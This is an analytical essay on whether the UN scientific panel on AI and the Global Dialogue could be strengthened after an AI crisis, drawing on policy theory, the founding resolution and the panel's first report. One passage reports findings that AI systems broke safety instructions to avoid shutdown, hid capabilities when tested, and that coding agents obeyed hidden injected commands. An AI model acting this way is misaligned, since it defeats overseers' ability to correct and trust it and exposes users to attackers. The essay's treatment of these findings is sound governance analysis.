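# The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI as institutions held ready for a crisis

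## The claim that weak institutions matter because of what a crisis could make of them

In August 2025, the United Nations created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to help governments deal with artificial intelligence. UN members had promised both bodies in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the UN General Assembly established them without a vote in resolution 79/325 (2025). The panel has forty experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, as the Global Solutions Initiative explains in *The UN reaches AI consensus now the real work begins*. They assess existing research on AI's risks, opportunities and effects once a year, and may issue short thematic briefs on single issues in between. The Dialogue is a yearly two-day meeting where governments, companies, scientists and civil society groups discuss how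 to govern AI. The panel's reports may not be prescriptive, and the Dialogue cannot bind its participants.

Someone who accepts that both bodies are weak can still argue that they matter. After a serious AI incident, governments could quickly strengthen a body that already has members, a mandate and some staff, while founding a new one might take too long. On this view, the panel and the Dialogue are latent crisis infrastructure, valuable mainly for what governments could turn them into. The argument has four premises.

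1. A serious AI shock would briefly make governments willing to act together.
2. Willing governments turn first to bodies that already exist.
3. Governments could upgrade the panel and the Dialogue quickly.
4. That possibility is worth more than the two bodies' ordinary work.

A *standing body* is an institution that exists between crises, with members, a mandate and some staff. An *AI shock* is an event involving AI that is harmful or alarming enough to put AI at the top of governments' agendas at once. The *window* is the short period afterward when governments accept measures they previously refused. An *upgrade* is a decision to give an existing body new tasks, powers, money or access to information. A *bypass* is a decision to respond to the shock through a new body or another forum even though a standing body exists.

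### Who has argued it

The closest published argument for AI comes from the London think tank Chatham House. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that binding coordination is close to impossible in normal times because the United States and China are rivals, international institutions are weak and private developers are wealthy. A crisis could create a narrow opening by shortening the time for decisions and weakening vetoes. The paper argues that the response then works best when it can draw on institutions, expertise and monitoring already in place. The first two premises make essentially the same claims.

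Wilkinson and colleagues do not extend the argument to the two UN bodies. They mention the panel and the Dialogue as efforts of an organisation that cannot override sovereign states and lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI, and they find no international institution that yet looks well suited to a global AI crisis. They suggest that the Dialogue might host informal talks about draft agreements, and that the panel is one of two possible homes for an audit of how well crisis prevention worked. They give the leading role to the AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, and want these to have formal crisis mandates. The premises about a quick upgrade and its relative worth are therefore a reconstruction, based on applying the Chatham House reasoning to two bodies for which its proponents proposed only small roles.

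Others value the two bodies for different reasons. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026), both veterans of the UN advisory body on AI, regard the panel and the Dialogue as a beginning. They want a coalition of willing states to start building an International Artificial Intelligence Agency now, with work on testing standards, incident reporting and the exchange of information about the most serious risks. They write that if governments wait for the first crisis, "we will already have failed". A defender of the four premises can agree, because the premises concern what the existing bodies are worth if nobody builds the agency in time. Wilkinson and colleagues call their own approach second-best.

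A disagreement about the panel's purpose is harder to reconcile. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, a former negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, sees the panel's promise in its regular work of building a body of evidence that governments of every kind can accept. He also describes how governments, unable to agree on detailed rules for the panel, settled for a vague resolution and left the members to write their own procedures. That vagueness could make a later upgrade easier, since there are fewer rules to undo. But the panel he describes is also a thin base to build on. Its forty members are scattered across the world, meet mostly online, and get support from a UN system whose agencies compete for mandates and money.

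### Windows and the events that open them

The American political scientist John Kingdon developed the idea of a policy window. His 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it, divides policymaking into three streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that officials think need action. The policy stream contains proposals that specialists have worked out, often years earlier. The politics stream covers elections, public mood and who is in office. These streams usually run separately, so a familiar problem with a familiar remedy can go untouched for decades. A window opens when someone has the chance to join all three, and it rarely stays open for long. Many windows close unused because attention moves to the next problem before officials can draft a solution from scratch.

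With a standing body already in place, governments would not have to use the window to fight again over its membership, seat and mandate. But somebody must also have drafted the plan for strengthening it in advance. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which cut the use of certain refrigerant gases under the treaty that protects the ozone layer. A full draft had been ready for years before governments came round to it. Moreover, Kingdon was describing policymaking in Washington. A UN decision has to pass through nearly two hundred capitals, each with its own politics stream, so a window in one of them, even the most powerful, may not be enough.

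A *focusing event* often opens a window. Kingdon used the term loosely, for disasters and crises but also for powerful symbols and a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, who has done most to make the idea testable, narrowed it to events that are sudden and relatively rare. People can reasonably call such an event harmful or see in it a sign of greater harm to come. The harm falls on a definable place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at practically the same time. Birkland's *After Disaster* compared the political aftermath of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found both successes and failures. Birkland (2018) later argued explicitly that Kingdon's notion was too broad.

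The narrow definition excludes much of what people worry about with AI. A slow loss of jobs would not qualify, however large, and a dangerous malfunction inside a company might not either. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that private firms hold most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail. Officials may therefore hear of an incident weeks after the developer does, and the public later still. If news of an event comes out in pieces, it may never get the attention of governments all at once.

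Even a true focusing event guarantees little. Birkland and Schwaeble (2019), in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, stress that such events vary in their effects over time and across policy fields. COVID-19 had the scale and urgency the theory requires, yet Wilkinson and colleagues judge that it left little durable international machinery, because states disputed its origin, treated expertise as partisan and blamed one another. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) also discusses the pandemic as a vast focusing event accompanied by misinformation and political polarisation. Wilkinson and colleagues expect the best results from a crisis whose nature nobody can deny, which hurts all the major powers alike, and which falls in a field with respected experts and existing channels for coordination. A failure that froze banks in New York, Shanghai and Frankfurt on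 the same morning would meet most of those conditions, while an AI-assisted attack by one state on another would meet few. The first premise is therefore plausible for some shocks and doubtful for others, and the kind of shock matters at least as much as its size.

### Why governments might start with what they have

The main support for the second premise comes from *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce*, a study of trade institutions since the nineteenth century by Jupille, Mattli and Snidal. They assume bounded rationality, meaning that decision-makers cannot survey every option and its distant consequences, and so settle for the first one that is good enough. States therefore work through a short list when they face a new problem. They first *use* the institution that everyone already associates with the subject, called the focal institution. An unknown virus such as SARS, for example,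 goes to the World Health Organization without much debate. If several candidates exist, states *select* among them, as with a North American trade dispute that might go to either a regional or a global forum. If none fits, they *change* the basic rules of one, for instance by revising its treaty. They *create* a new institution only when all this fails.

The theory predicts that governments will start with something they already have. That favors standing bodies in general, but it is much less clear that it favors the panel and the Dialogue. Governments would bypass both by turning to another existing forum, just as they would by founding a new agency, and AI has plenty of other forums: the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies), the G7, the G20, the European Union, and the network of AI safety institutes. None of them has the role in AI that the World Health Organization has when a new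 virus appears.

A second difficulty with the same reasoning is that states that settle for the first acceptable option may use a body as it is. After a shock, they could ask the panel for a thematic brief, discuss it at the next Dialogue and consider the matter dealt with. The two bodies would then be central to the response but no stronger than before. Governments would strengthen them only if they found them inadequate but still worth keeping.

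When existing institutions are glaringly inadequate, governments may not keep them. Jupille and colleagues describe the creation of new institutions as rare, but most likely after a systemic breakdown or in a major crisis. Their example is the institutions that followed the Second World War, including the World Bank and NATO. If that holds for AI, institutions held ready for a crisis would be useful mainly after an event bad enough to discredit inaction but not the institutions themselves. A small shock would not make governments willing to act, and a very large one may tempt them to start afresh.

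### Zombies

All of this assumes that a weak body will still be working when the shock comes. The best-known evidence that many are not comes from the political scientist Julia Gray. In *Life, Death, or Zombie* (2018), she examined seventy international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013, all of which aimed at free trade among their members. For each year, she checked whether each organisation met and whether its members traded with one another at least as much as a gravity model predicts. (Such a model estimates the trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and ties such as a common border or language.) An organisation counted as alive if it met and its members reached the predicted level of trade, and as a zombie if it kept meeting while trade fell short. It counted as dead if the standard yearbook of international organisations listed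 it as inactive or did not list it.

Across all the years, about 52 per cent of the organisations were alive, nearly 38 per cent were zombies and about 10 per cent were dead. Organisations were more likely to be alive if their secretariat had real autonomy and was based in a city where capable people want to live. Gray used the city as a stand-in for the quality of the staff. This counts against keeping a weak body in reserve, because if able people leave an organisation that has nothing to do, governments that turn to it ten years later will find it without the staff it needs.

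But a trade measure cannot show how useful a dormant body would be in an emergency, and some of Gray's own evidence suggests that one can be useful. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little for trade in its first fifteen years. After civil war broke out in Liberia, it moved into security in 1990 and went on to build what many observers regard as the most effective peacekeeping apparatus in Africa. The Arab Maghreb Union is a weaker example. Its members met in full in 2012, after the Arab Spring, for the first time in eighteen years, but Gray reports mostly plans for further integration from this revival. She adds that states could in principle set up an organisation to lie dormant until they need it, but that this is more common in security than in economics.

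More recently, in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, Gray (2026) has herself argued that stagnation can be politically useful. Her reasoning is that an organisation with minimal operations preserves legal authority, institutional memory and the means of coordination at low cost, and governments can revive it when conditions change. Her example is the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which lost its purpose when Marshall Plan money ran out in the 1950s but kept meeting and became the OECD in 1961. This example illustrates survival better than use in a crisis, because the change took years and no sudden shock drove it. American officials had also created the organisation in 1948 instead of using the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank or a UN commission for Europe, all of which already existed.

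Gray's most useful contribution may be her distinction between organisations that stall because their members will not authorise anything and those that stall because their staff cannot deliver what the members want. A shock can remove the first obstacle overnight but does nothing about the second, and a body denied people and money in quiet years will be short of both when a crisis gives it a chance to act. Gray's brief offers cases but no count, so it does not show how often dormant bodies revive. *Death of international organizations*, by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, finds that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 have died. That share is higher than Gray's 10 per cent, but her figure counts years of inactivity, while Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's counts organisations over two centuries.

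### What the possibility would have to be worth

The fourth premise holds if the possibility of upgrading the panel and the Dialogue in a crisis is worth more than *W*, the value of their ordinary reports and meetings. Let *p* be the chance that a shock makes an upgrade possible while the two bodies still exist, *u* the chance that governments then upgrade them, and *G* the good that the upgrade does beyond what governments would have achieved without them. The possibility is worth *p* × *u* × *G*, so the premise requires this product to exceed *W*. If, for illustration, *p* is one half and *u* is one fifth, *G* must be more than ten times *W*.

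That could be true, because the ordinary work may achieve little and a panel with access to information about dangerous systems might achieve a lot. But the factors multiply, so a low value for any of them makes the product low. Survival is uncertain because a review of the Global Digital Compact at the General Assembly's 82nd session may decide whether the two bodies continue. *G* is the easiest factor to overestimate, since governments willing to act might have done as well through the G7 or a new agency. *W* also depends on *u*, because governments are unlikely to give new powers to a panel whose reports they have learned to ignore. The regular work that Oweke cares about therefore also makes an upgrade conceivable, and the premise probably contrasts the two too sharply.

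### Five questions for every case

Estimates of this kind need to be based on cases. The Chernobyl disaster, the 2008 financial crisis and three epidemics all occurred in fields that already had standing bodies, and the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident of 2026 is a case in the two UN bodies' own field. Asking the same five questions about each makes these different events comparable.

1. What existed before the shock? A body with inspectors and a budget is a different starting point from one with a mailing list.
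2. What changed, and how fast? A new treaty, a bigger budget and a warmer communiqué are not the same thing, and a change that takes three years has probably missed the window.
3. Who decided, and who could block? The answer shows whose willingness the first premise is really about.
4. Would it have happened without the body? This is the hardest to answer and the one on which the claim depends most, because a government that wants a result can often get it by another route. Evidence that officials weighed an alternative and rejected it is worth more here than the bare fact that they used the body.
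5. Did the change last? Powers granted in a fright can lapse once attention moves on, and some exist only on paper until the next emergency, when governments find out whether anyone will honour them.

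## What the 2025 resolution allows the two bodies to do

### An advisory body that stopped short of an agency

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened nearly forty people from governments, companies, universities and civil society to advise on the international governance of AI, including what a new international AI agency might do. The group, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, made seven recommendations in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), but did not recommend creating an agency. Its members had concluded that nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They recommended only what seemed achievable within a year.

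Their lighter scheme included a scientific panel, a policy dialogue twice a year and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to serve both. They designed parts of it with emergencies in mind. Besides its annual report, the panel would publish ad hoc reports on emerging issues, especially new risks. At the dialogue, governments could voluntarily share information about AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies. The members also hoped that regular contact between governments that disagree would help prepare them to cooperate in a global crisis.

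The closing chapter suggests that if the risks grew more serious and more concentrated, governments might need a stronger institution to investigate reports of incidents, verify that states kept their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. Possible thresholds for starting to build one are the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence.

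This is the closest the two bodies' founding documents come to the idea of latent crisis infrastructure, and it supports that idea only in part. AI developers could cross all three thresholds without a disaster, and so without the attention that a disaster brings. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI also warned that waiting for a threat to emerge may mean responding too late. Its members were vague about the panel's future. In one passage they suggested that it could evolve as needs change, but a little later they foresaw a new institution for monitoring severe risks, giving as examples the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Financial Stability Board, which watches for dangers to the world's financial system. On that second reading, a shock would lead to a new institution instead of a larger role for the panel, which would continue its scientific work.

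Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, which promised both bodies, on 22 September 2024, in the same month as the report. The compact was an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. Talks on the two bodies' terms began in January 2025, according to *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, by the civil society project CADE. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks as co-facilitators. The President of the UN General Assembly, rather than either country, submitted the draft resolution, according to the Assembly's record of it. The Assembly adopted it on 26 August 2025.

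### What the text rules out

Resolution 79/325, formally the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), is four pages long, with a short preamble and twelve numbered paragraphs. It contains no provision for emergencies. The Assembly also left out the incident sharing and the AI office that the Advisory Body had proposed.

Neither body may deal with military AI. The Assembly put this limit in the resolution's preamble, which usually states background and purpose, but governments treat it as a rule. When the panel's co-chairs first briefed the Assembly, in June 2026, Russia's delegate insisted that they keep to purely non-military uses, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the co-chairs, agreed that military applications were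 off limits. He added that AI systems able to find weaknesses in software raise security problems beyond the military, because criminals and terrorists can use them too. The limit could be hard to apply in an emergency, because weeks may pass after a large AI-assisted cyberattack before anyone knows whether a gang or an army was behind it. In that time, a government that wanted the panel to stay out could claim that the matter was military.

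The panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can, for example, report that a safeguard fails in a given share of tests, but it cannot tell governments to require a better one. Bengio defended the rule at the briefing, arguing that a panel that made recommendations would quickly become politicised and that bringing in the values and choices of different countries is the Dialogue's job. China hoped for practical and actionable recommendations, and the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc for which Oweke had negotiated, asked whether the report would contain any. The European Union and the United Kingdom asked how the panel would tell governments that its findings warranted action without overstepping its mandate. Bengio replied in part that the panel can describe the stakes, which are very high for some risks and manageable for others.

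The panel is limited to existing research, so it has no authority to test a model, inspect a company or demand documents. Bengio spoke of an evidence gap because studies of AI's effects take months or years to carry out and publish, and companies deploy the technology without waiting for them. In the first weeks after an AI shock, there may be almost no research to synthesise, and the panel would depend on whatever the developer, the victims and outside investigators chose to publish.

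The two-day Dialogue takes place alongside other UN conferences, alternating between Geneva and New York. The Assembly scheduled the first two meetings for 2026 and 2027 and made no provision for an extra session. The co-chairs of each meeting write a non-binding summary. If a crisis began a month after one Dialogue, participants would wait most of a year for the next, unless governments agreed to meet in some other form.

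Neither body gets new money from the UN budget. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the panel's secretariat, with staff from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count* points out that when the Assembly adopted the resolution, that office had secured only a handful of posts and relied heavily on voluntary funding. The UN was also cutting its workforce at the time. At the June briefing, Bengio asked delegates to help pay for more in-person meetings.

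The two bodies' survival is in doubt because the resolution's last paragraph provides only that the Assembly "may" decide on their continuation at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The resolution has no expiry date, so they would presumably continue if the Assembly did nothing, but the text does not state this.

### Where it leaves room

The clause on thematic briefs is the most useful one in a crisis. The panel may write them "as it deems necessary", so it needs no request or approval from governments, and it can choose any non-military subject. However, the Assembly asked for one annual summary report "including thematic briefs", and a strict reader could conclude that the briefs must appear inside that report. The panel and governments have read the clause more broadly. Bengio promised ad hoc briefs throughout the year, and the EU pointed to the clause when it asked how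 the panel would produce rapid assessments between reports, suggesting topics that included cybersecurity and malicious use by non-state actors. Oweke notes that the briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. A hasty brief on a disputed incident could damage the panel's standing for years.

The panel may also set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. By June 2026 it had seven working groups, including one on security. A small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each, met weekly to handle urgent drafting decisions. With this structure, the panel could probably turn to a new subject within days. It could contact engineers at the company concerned or staff at the national AI safety institutes, though none of them would have to answer.

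The co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views. The Assembly set no dates for these sessions, so the co-chairs could address all 193 member states after a crisis, months before the next Dialogue.

The resolution also gives governments one formal occasion to reach an agreement. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, are to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, as an input to the review of the Global Digital Compact. Any agreement will be non-binding, but if a crisis came shortly before the consultations, diplomats would already have a process and people to chair it.

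Governments disagree about how broadly to interpret these clauses. At the June briefing, India called the terms a carefully negotiated balance and urged strict adherence to them. Costa Rica, which had helped to negotiate them, described the arrangement as the start of a flexible and evolving conversation. Strengthening the two bodies after a crisis would require many governments to take Costa Rica's view, including some whose positions now resemble India's.

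### What changed between the drafts

The second, third and fourth revisions (rev2, rev3 and rev4) of the UN General Assembly's draft *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* show which parts of the text were bargained over. Rev4 dates from 17 July 2025, less than six weeks before adoption.

| Provision | Rev2 | Rev3 | Rev4 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political result of the first two Dialogues | A chapter on AI in the Compact review | A separate Assembly resolution on AI governance | A negotiated declaration | Consultations on common understandings |
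| Military limit | Only a mention of the Compact's non-military scope | Covers the resolution | Covers the resolution and both bodies' activities | As in rev4 |
| Panel's updates to the Assembly | One a year | Up to two | Up to two | Up to two |
| Working groups and outside experts | No mention | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Encouraged | Required | Required | Required |
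| Governments' nominations to the panel | Due consideration | Due consideration | No mention | Due consideration |
| Limit on similar members | None | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
| Decision on the two bodies' future | Compulsory review | Optional | Optional | Optional |

The largest cut was to the planned political outcome. Under rev3, the Assembly would have adopted a resolution on AI governance before the Compact review. Rev4 replaced this with a declaration that governments would negotiate and that companies and civil society groups could endorse. CADE identifies this as that draft's main substantive change. The final text drops the declaration and replaces "negotiations" with "consultations". Governments thus gave up a deadline for producing a joint text on AI. Such a text could have given the panel new tasks without a separate process.

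Between the rev2 and rev3 drafts, the panel gained its working groups, its outside experts and a second yearly appearance before the General Assembly. The military limit applied only to the resolution itself in rev3, but from rev4 onward it also restricts what the panel and the Dialogue may do.

The non-prescriptive report, the restriction to existing research, the two-day meeting and the reliance on existing resources were all in rev2 and did not change in any later round. Governments had apparently settled on a low-cost advisory arrangement early and spent the summer arguing about other things. This suggests that a quick upgrade would be difficult, because new powers or money would mean reopening the points they had agreed on most easily.

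### Who steers the panel

One of the hardest arguments was about the panel's independence from governments. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted a larger part in nominating experts and a loose channel through which governments could give administrative guidance. Rich countries fiercely opposed any such channel. The drafts fit his account. The clause on governments' nominations disappeared in rev4 and returned in the final text, while no version from rev2 onward contains a channel for guidance. After the adoption, Iraq's delegate, speaking on behalf of the Group of 77, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility", and the EU stressed the panel's scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

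Negotiators agreed more easily on protecting the panel from large technology companies and from the UN. Oweke writes that governments did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to draw on agencies across the UN system. The office still coordinates the secretariat, but the UN describes its role as logistical, administrative and supportive. The panel's findings do not need UN approval.

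In practice, this independence is clearest when the AI panel is compared with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. The IPCC's plenary of all member states decides its rules of procedure, including those on conflicts of interest and report approval. Governments help choose the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while scientists keep control of the evidence. An assessment takes six to seven years. The AI panel has no plenary, so, according to Oweke, its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must both write and apply the procedures.

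The panel can work fast because governments don't have to approve its text. Delegates from nearly two hundred governments could hardly approve a text on an AI incident in the days when it mattered most. The IPCC's approval procedure is slow, but a government that has approved a summary cannot easily dismiss it afterwards. The Advisory Body credited the drafting of IPCC reports with making cooperation easier. Any government can dismiss a brief from the AI panel as the opinion of forty individuals, and after a shock some would have strong reasons to do so.

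The panel has since filled some of the gaps. At a meeting in Madrid in April 2026, its members decided that no member could veto the majority's view. Each member reads the finished report and either signs off or refuses, and any refusal appears at the end. No one refused to sign off on the first report. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate who is the other co-chair, told the Assembly that the panel also restricts access to its meetings and documents. Because the Assembly never prescribed these rules, the panel can presumably change them, for example to let a smaller group approve an urgent brief. Governments may find it harder to trust rules they cannot read. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the United Kingdom urged the members in February to publish their procedures.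 In June, the United Kingdom was still asking whether they would publish their method.

### The members and the vote

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the applications, and Guterres recommended forty people, 19 women and 21 men. They come from universities, companies, civil society and the technical community. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* reports that they include two Americans and nationals of Iran, Israel and Russia. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. He doubts the panel can stay free of the industry's influence, but those members may also understand an incident at a leading developer sooner than their colleagues.

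The Assembly usually makes such appointments without a vote, but on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for one. The list passed 117 to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the 193 members cast no recorded vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee because of that person's links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

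The American objection went much further. The US delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes could influence, and complained that the panel's selection had not been transparent, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

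Less than six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution pass without a vote, though it could easily have asked for one. On the same morning in August 2025, it demanded a recorded vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. The consensus that created the two bodies therefore showed little more than that Washington was willing to tolerate them for the moment.

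The February vote also showed that the United States could not stop the Assembly from acting, since no country has a veto there. A majority could give the panel new tasks over American objections. But many of the most advanced AI systems belong to American companies, and the Assembly would have much more trouble getting the panel information about those systems if the US government did not want the companies to cooperate.

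## What the panel and the Dialogue did in ordinary times

The fourth premise compares a possible upgrade with the two bodies' ordinary work, and by the summer of 2026 they had done enough of that work to judge. The panel first met in March, a month after the Assembly appointed its members. It published a Preliminary Report on 1 July, and governments met in Geneva for the first Dialogue five days later.

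### A report in three months

The forty members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) prepared their report in one three-day in-person meeting and more than sixty online meetings. Ressa told reporters at the launch that the writing took about a month and a half (UN transcript). The panel had help from three drafters from the United Nations University and nine rapporteurs from across the UN system. Money and in-kind support came from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, and the secretariat acknowledges that the panel could not have done its job without them.

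The report covers seven domains: the science of AI and where it is heading; its uses in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security and the environment; human rights, information and democracy; culture, personal autonomy and child safety; and governance. Ressa said that the text was the minimum all the members agreed on, and that they were therefore at least as concerned as it suggested.

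Some of the panel's strongest warnings concern AI agents, systems that plan and act toward a goal using whatever tools they have. One study the panel cites found that the length of software tasks agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months. Members found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. In laboratory tests, AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and can hide their capabilities, which makes reassuring test results hard to trust. Attackers also got widely used coding agents to run malicious instructions in up to 84 per cent of attempts by hiding commands in documents and code the agents read. The members concluded that institutions designed for static models, and for software with a person in the loop, do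 not fit agents. They want rules on liability and incident reporting to account for who controlled an agent when it caused harm.

The panel's other main theme is what it calls the evidence dilemma. Governments can act now on thin evidence, or wait for better evidence and risk being too late to intervene. The evidence is thin partly because developers largely design the safety tests for their own models and choose most of the results that government experts see. The members consider the dilemma serious but not insurmountable, and point to independent testing, monitoring after release and incident databases as partial remedies.

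The panel left much undecided. It could not say whether AI's gains on single tasks will add up to growth across whole economies, and the forecasts it collected range from a productivity gain of under 1 per cent in ten years to a tenfold rise in output. On jobs, it cited both a relative decline of roughly 15 per cent among young Americans in exposed occupations and Danish data that show almost no effect. It also could not tell how far AI has raised the risk of an engineered pandemic. The gap in its knowledge of remedies would matter most after a shock. The panel counted more than forty types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company pledges, but found little evidence of how well they work, so governments in a hurry to adopt something would get a list of options and not much help in choosing among them.

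Reporters at the launch repeatedly asked for recommendations. One from Al Jazeera pointed out that the US government had withdrawn two of Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable 5, and had restored access only the night before. He asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before their release. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the panel's role. But the members went further in their report, writing that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems and describing a UN platform as a promising place for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists. The panel had thus begun to go beyond describing problems, though without prescribing remedies, before any government treated it as a crisis institution.

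The members also wrote that they were ready to take on new tasks from governments, the closest they came to asking for a larger role. The thematic briefs they planned had little to do with emergencies, with the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments named as likely subjects. However, the first brief to appear, announced in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), dealt with an actual incident.

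### A definition without developers

Two weeks after the launch, Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticised the report's definition of AI by comparing it with earlier official ones. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that serves "human-defined objectives" and is "designed" to operate with some autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023, and the EU restored "designed" in its AI Act the following year. The panel described systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning objectives or anyone who sets them. Salvaggio argues that this wording hides the responsibility of the people who build AI, and that governments will copy the omission into their policies. He attributes the omission partly to Bengio's recent warnings about AI as a threat to human survival, which stress systems that act in ways their designers do not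 foresee.

Bengio had come close to answering this criticism at the launch, when he told reporters that humans develop the technology under rules and incentives that societies can change. The members also discuss developers at length outside the definition. They write that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill and that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable". Salvaggio quotes a similar passage but thinks much of the report undermines it. The criticism seems right about the definition but overstated about the report as a whole.

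The panel's wording would matter more after an accident. "The agent escaped" and "the company gave an unreliable agent access to the internet" can describe the same event, but the first leads governments to look for better control techniques and the second for someone to hold liable. A panel that writes the first authoritative account of an incident will influence how governments respond, even if it recommends nothing.

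### Two days in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, counted more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Other counts range from 2,200 people in the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* to more than 4,200 in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

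The meeting followed six months of consultations and more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the computing power, skills and institutions to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. The agenda had separate sessions on capacity-building, safety, AI's opportunities and wider effects, and human rights and human oversight. Guterres opened the meeting by calling for a global system of governance. He proposed a pledge on child safety and asked for guaranteed access for developing countries. He also renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons, a subject the Dialogue's mandate excludes.

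The governments' statements differed more than the agenda suggests. According to Tanner and colleagues, the European Commission official who spoke for the EU stressed that governments need independent scientific findings they can trust, and warned against a race to the bottom. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns compared the texts in *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) and found that the joint statement by the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did the statements by Japan and Türkiye. In *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, a think tank run jointly by developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress.

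The United States had voted against the panel's members in February. It still came, but sent only a working-level official, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. She spoke about adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. Both leading AI powers were also building their own forums that summer. In late June, 34 other countries signed a joint American statement on AI opportunity in Washington. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier.

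The co-chairs have since published their summary. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital office (ODET), lists the four areas in which they saw views converging. Participants agreed that AI holds promise for development if governments weigh its risks and build capacity; that deep divides in computing power, data and skills persist; that human rights, and children in particular, need protection; and that nobody can govern AI alone. Safe and secure AI was one of the Dialogue's four themes and had a session of nearly three hours, but none of these four points deals with dangerous systems as such. The first Dialogue therefore gave governments little to build on in the area where they most need agreement before a crisis.

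### The case for the ordinary work

Some supporters of the panel and the Dialogue think the two bodies matter even without a disaster, because they give governments a common set of facts, include countries that other forums leave out, and help those countries get access to AI.

The second of these benefits is the easiest to document. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private meeting of AI policy experts without naming the speakers. Several participants saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments in the South to influence global AI governance. Other participants found the discussion abstract and the way forward unclear.

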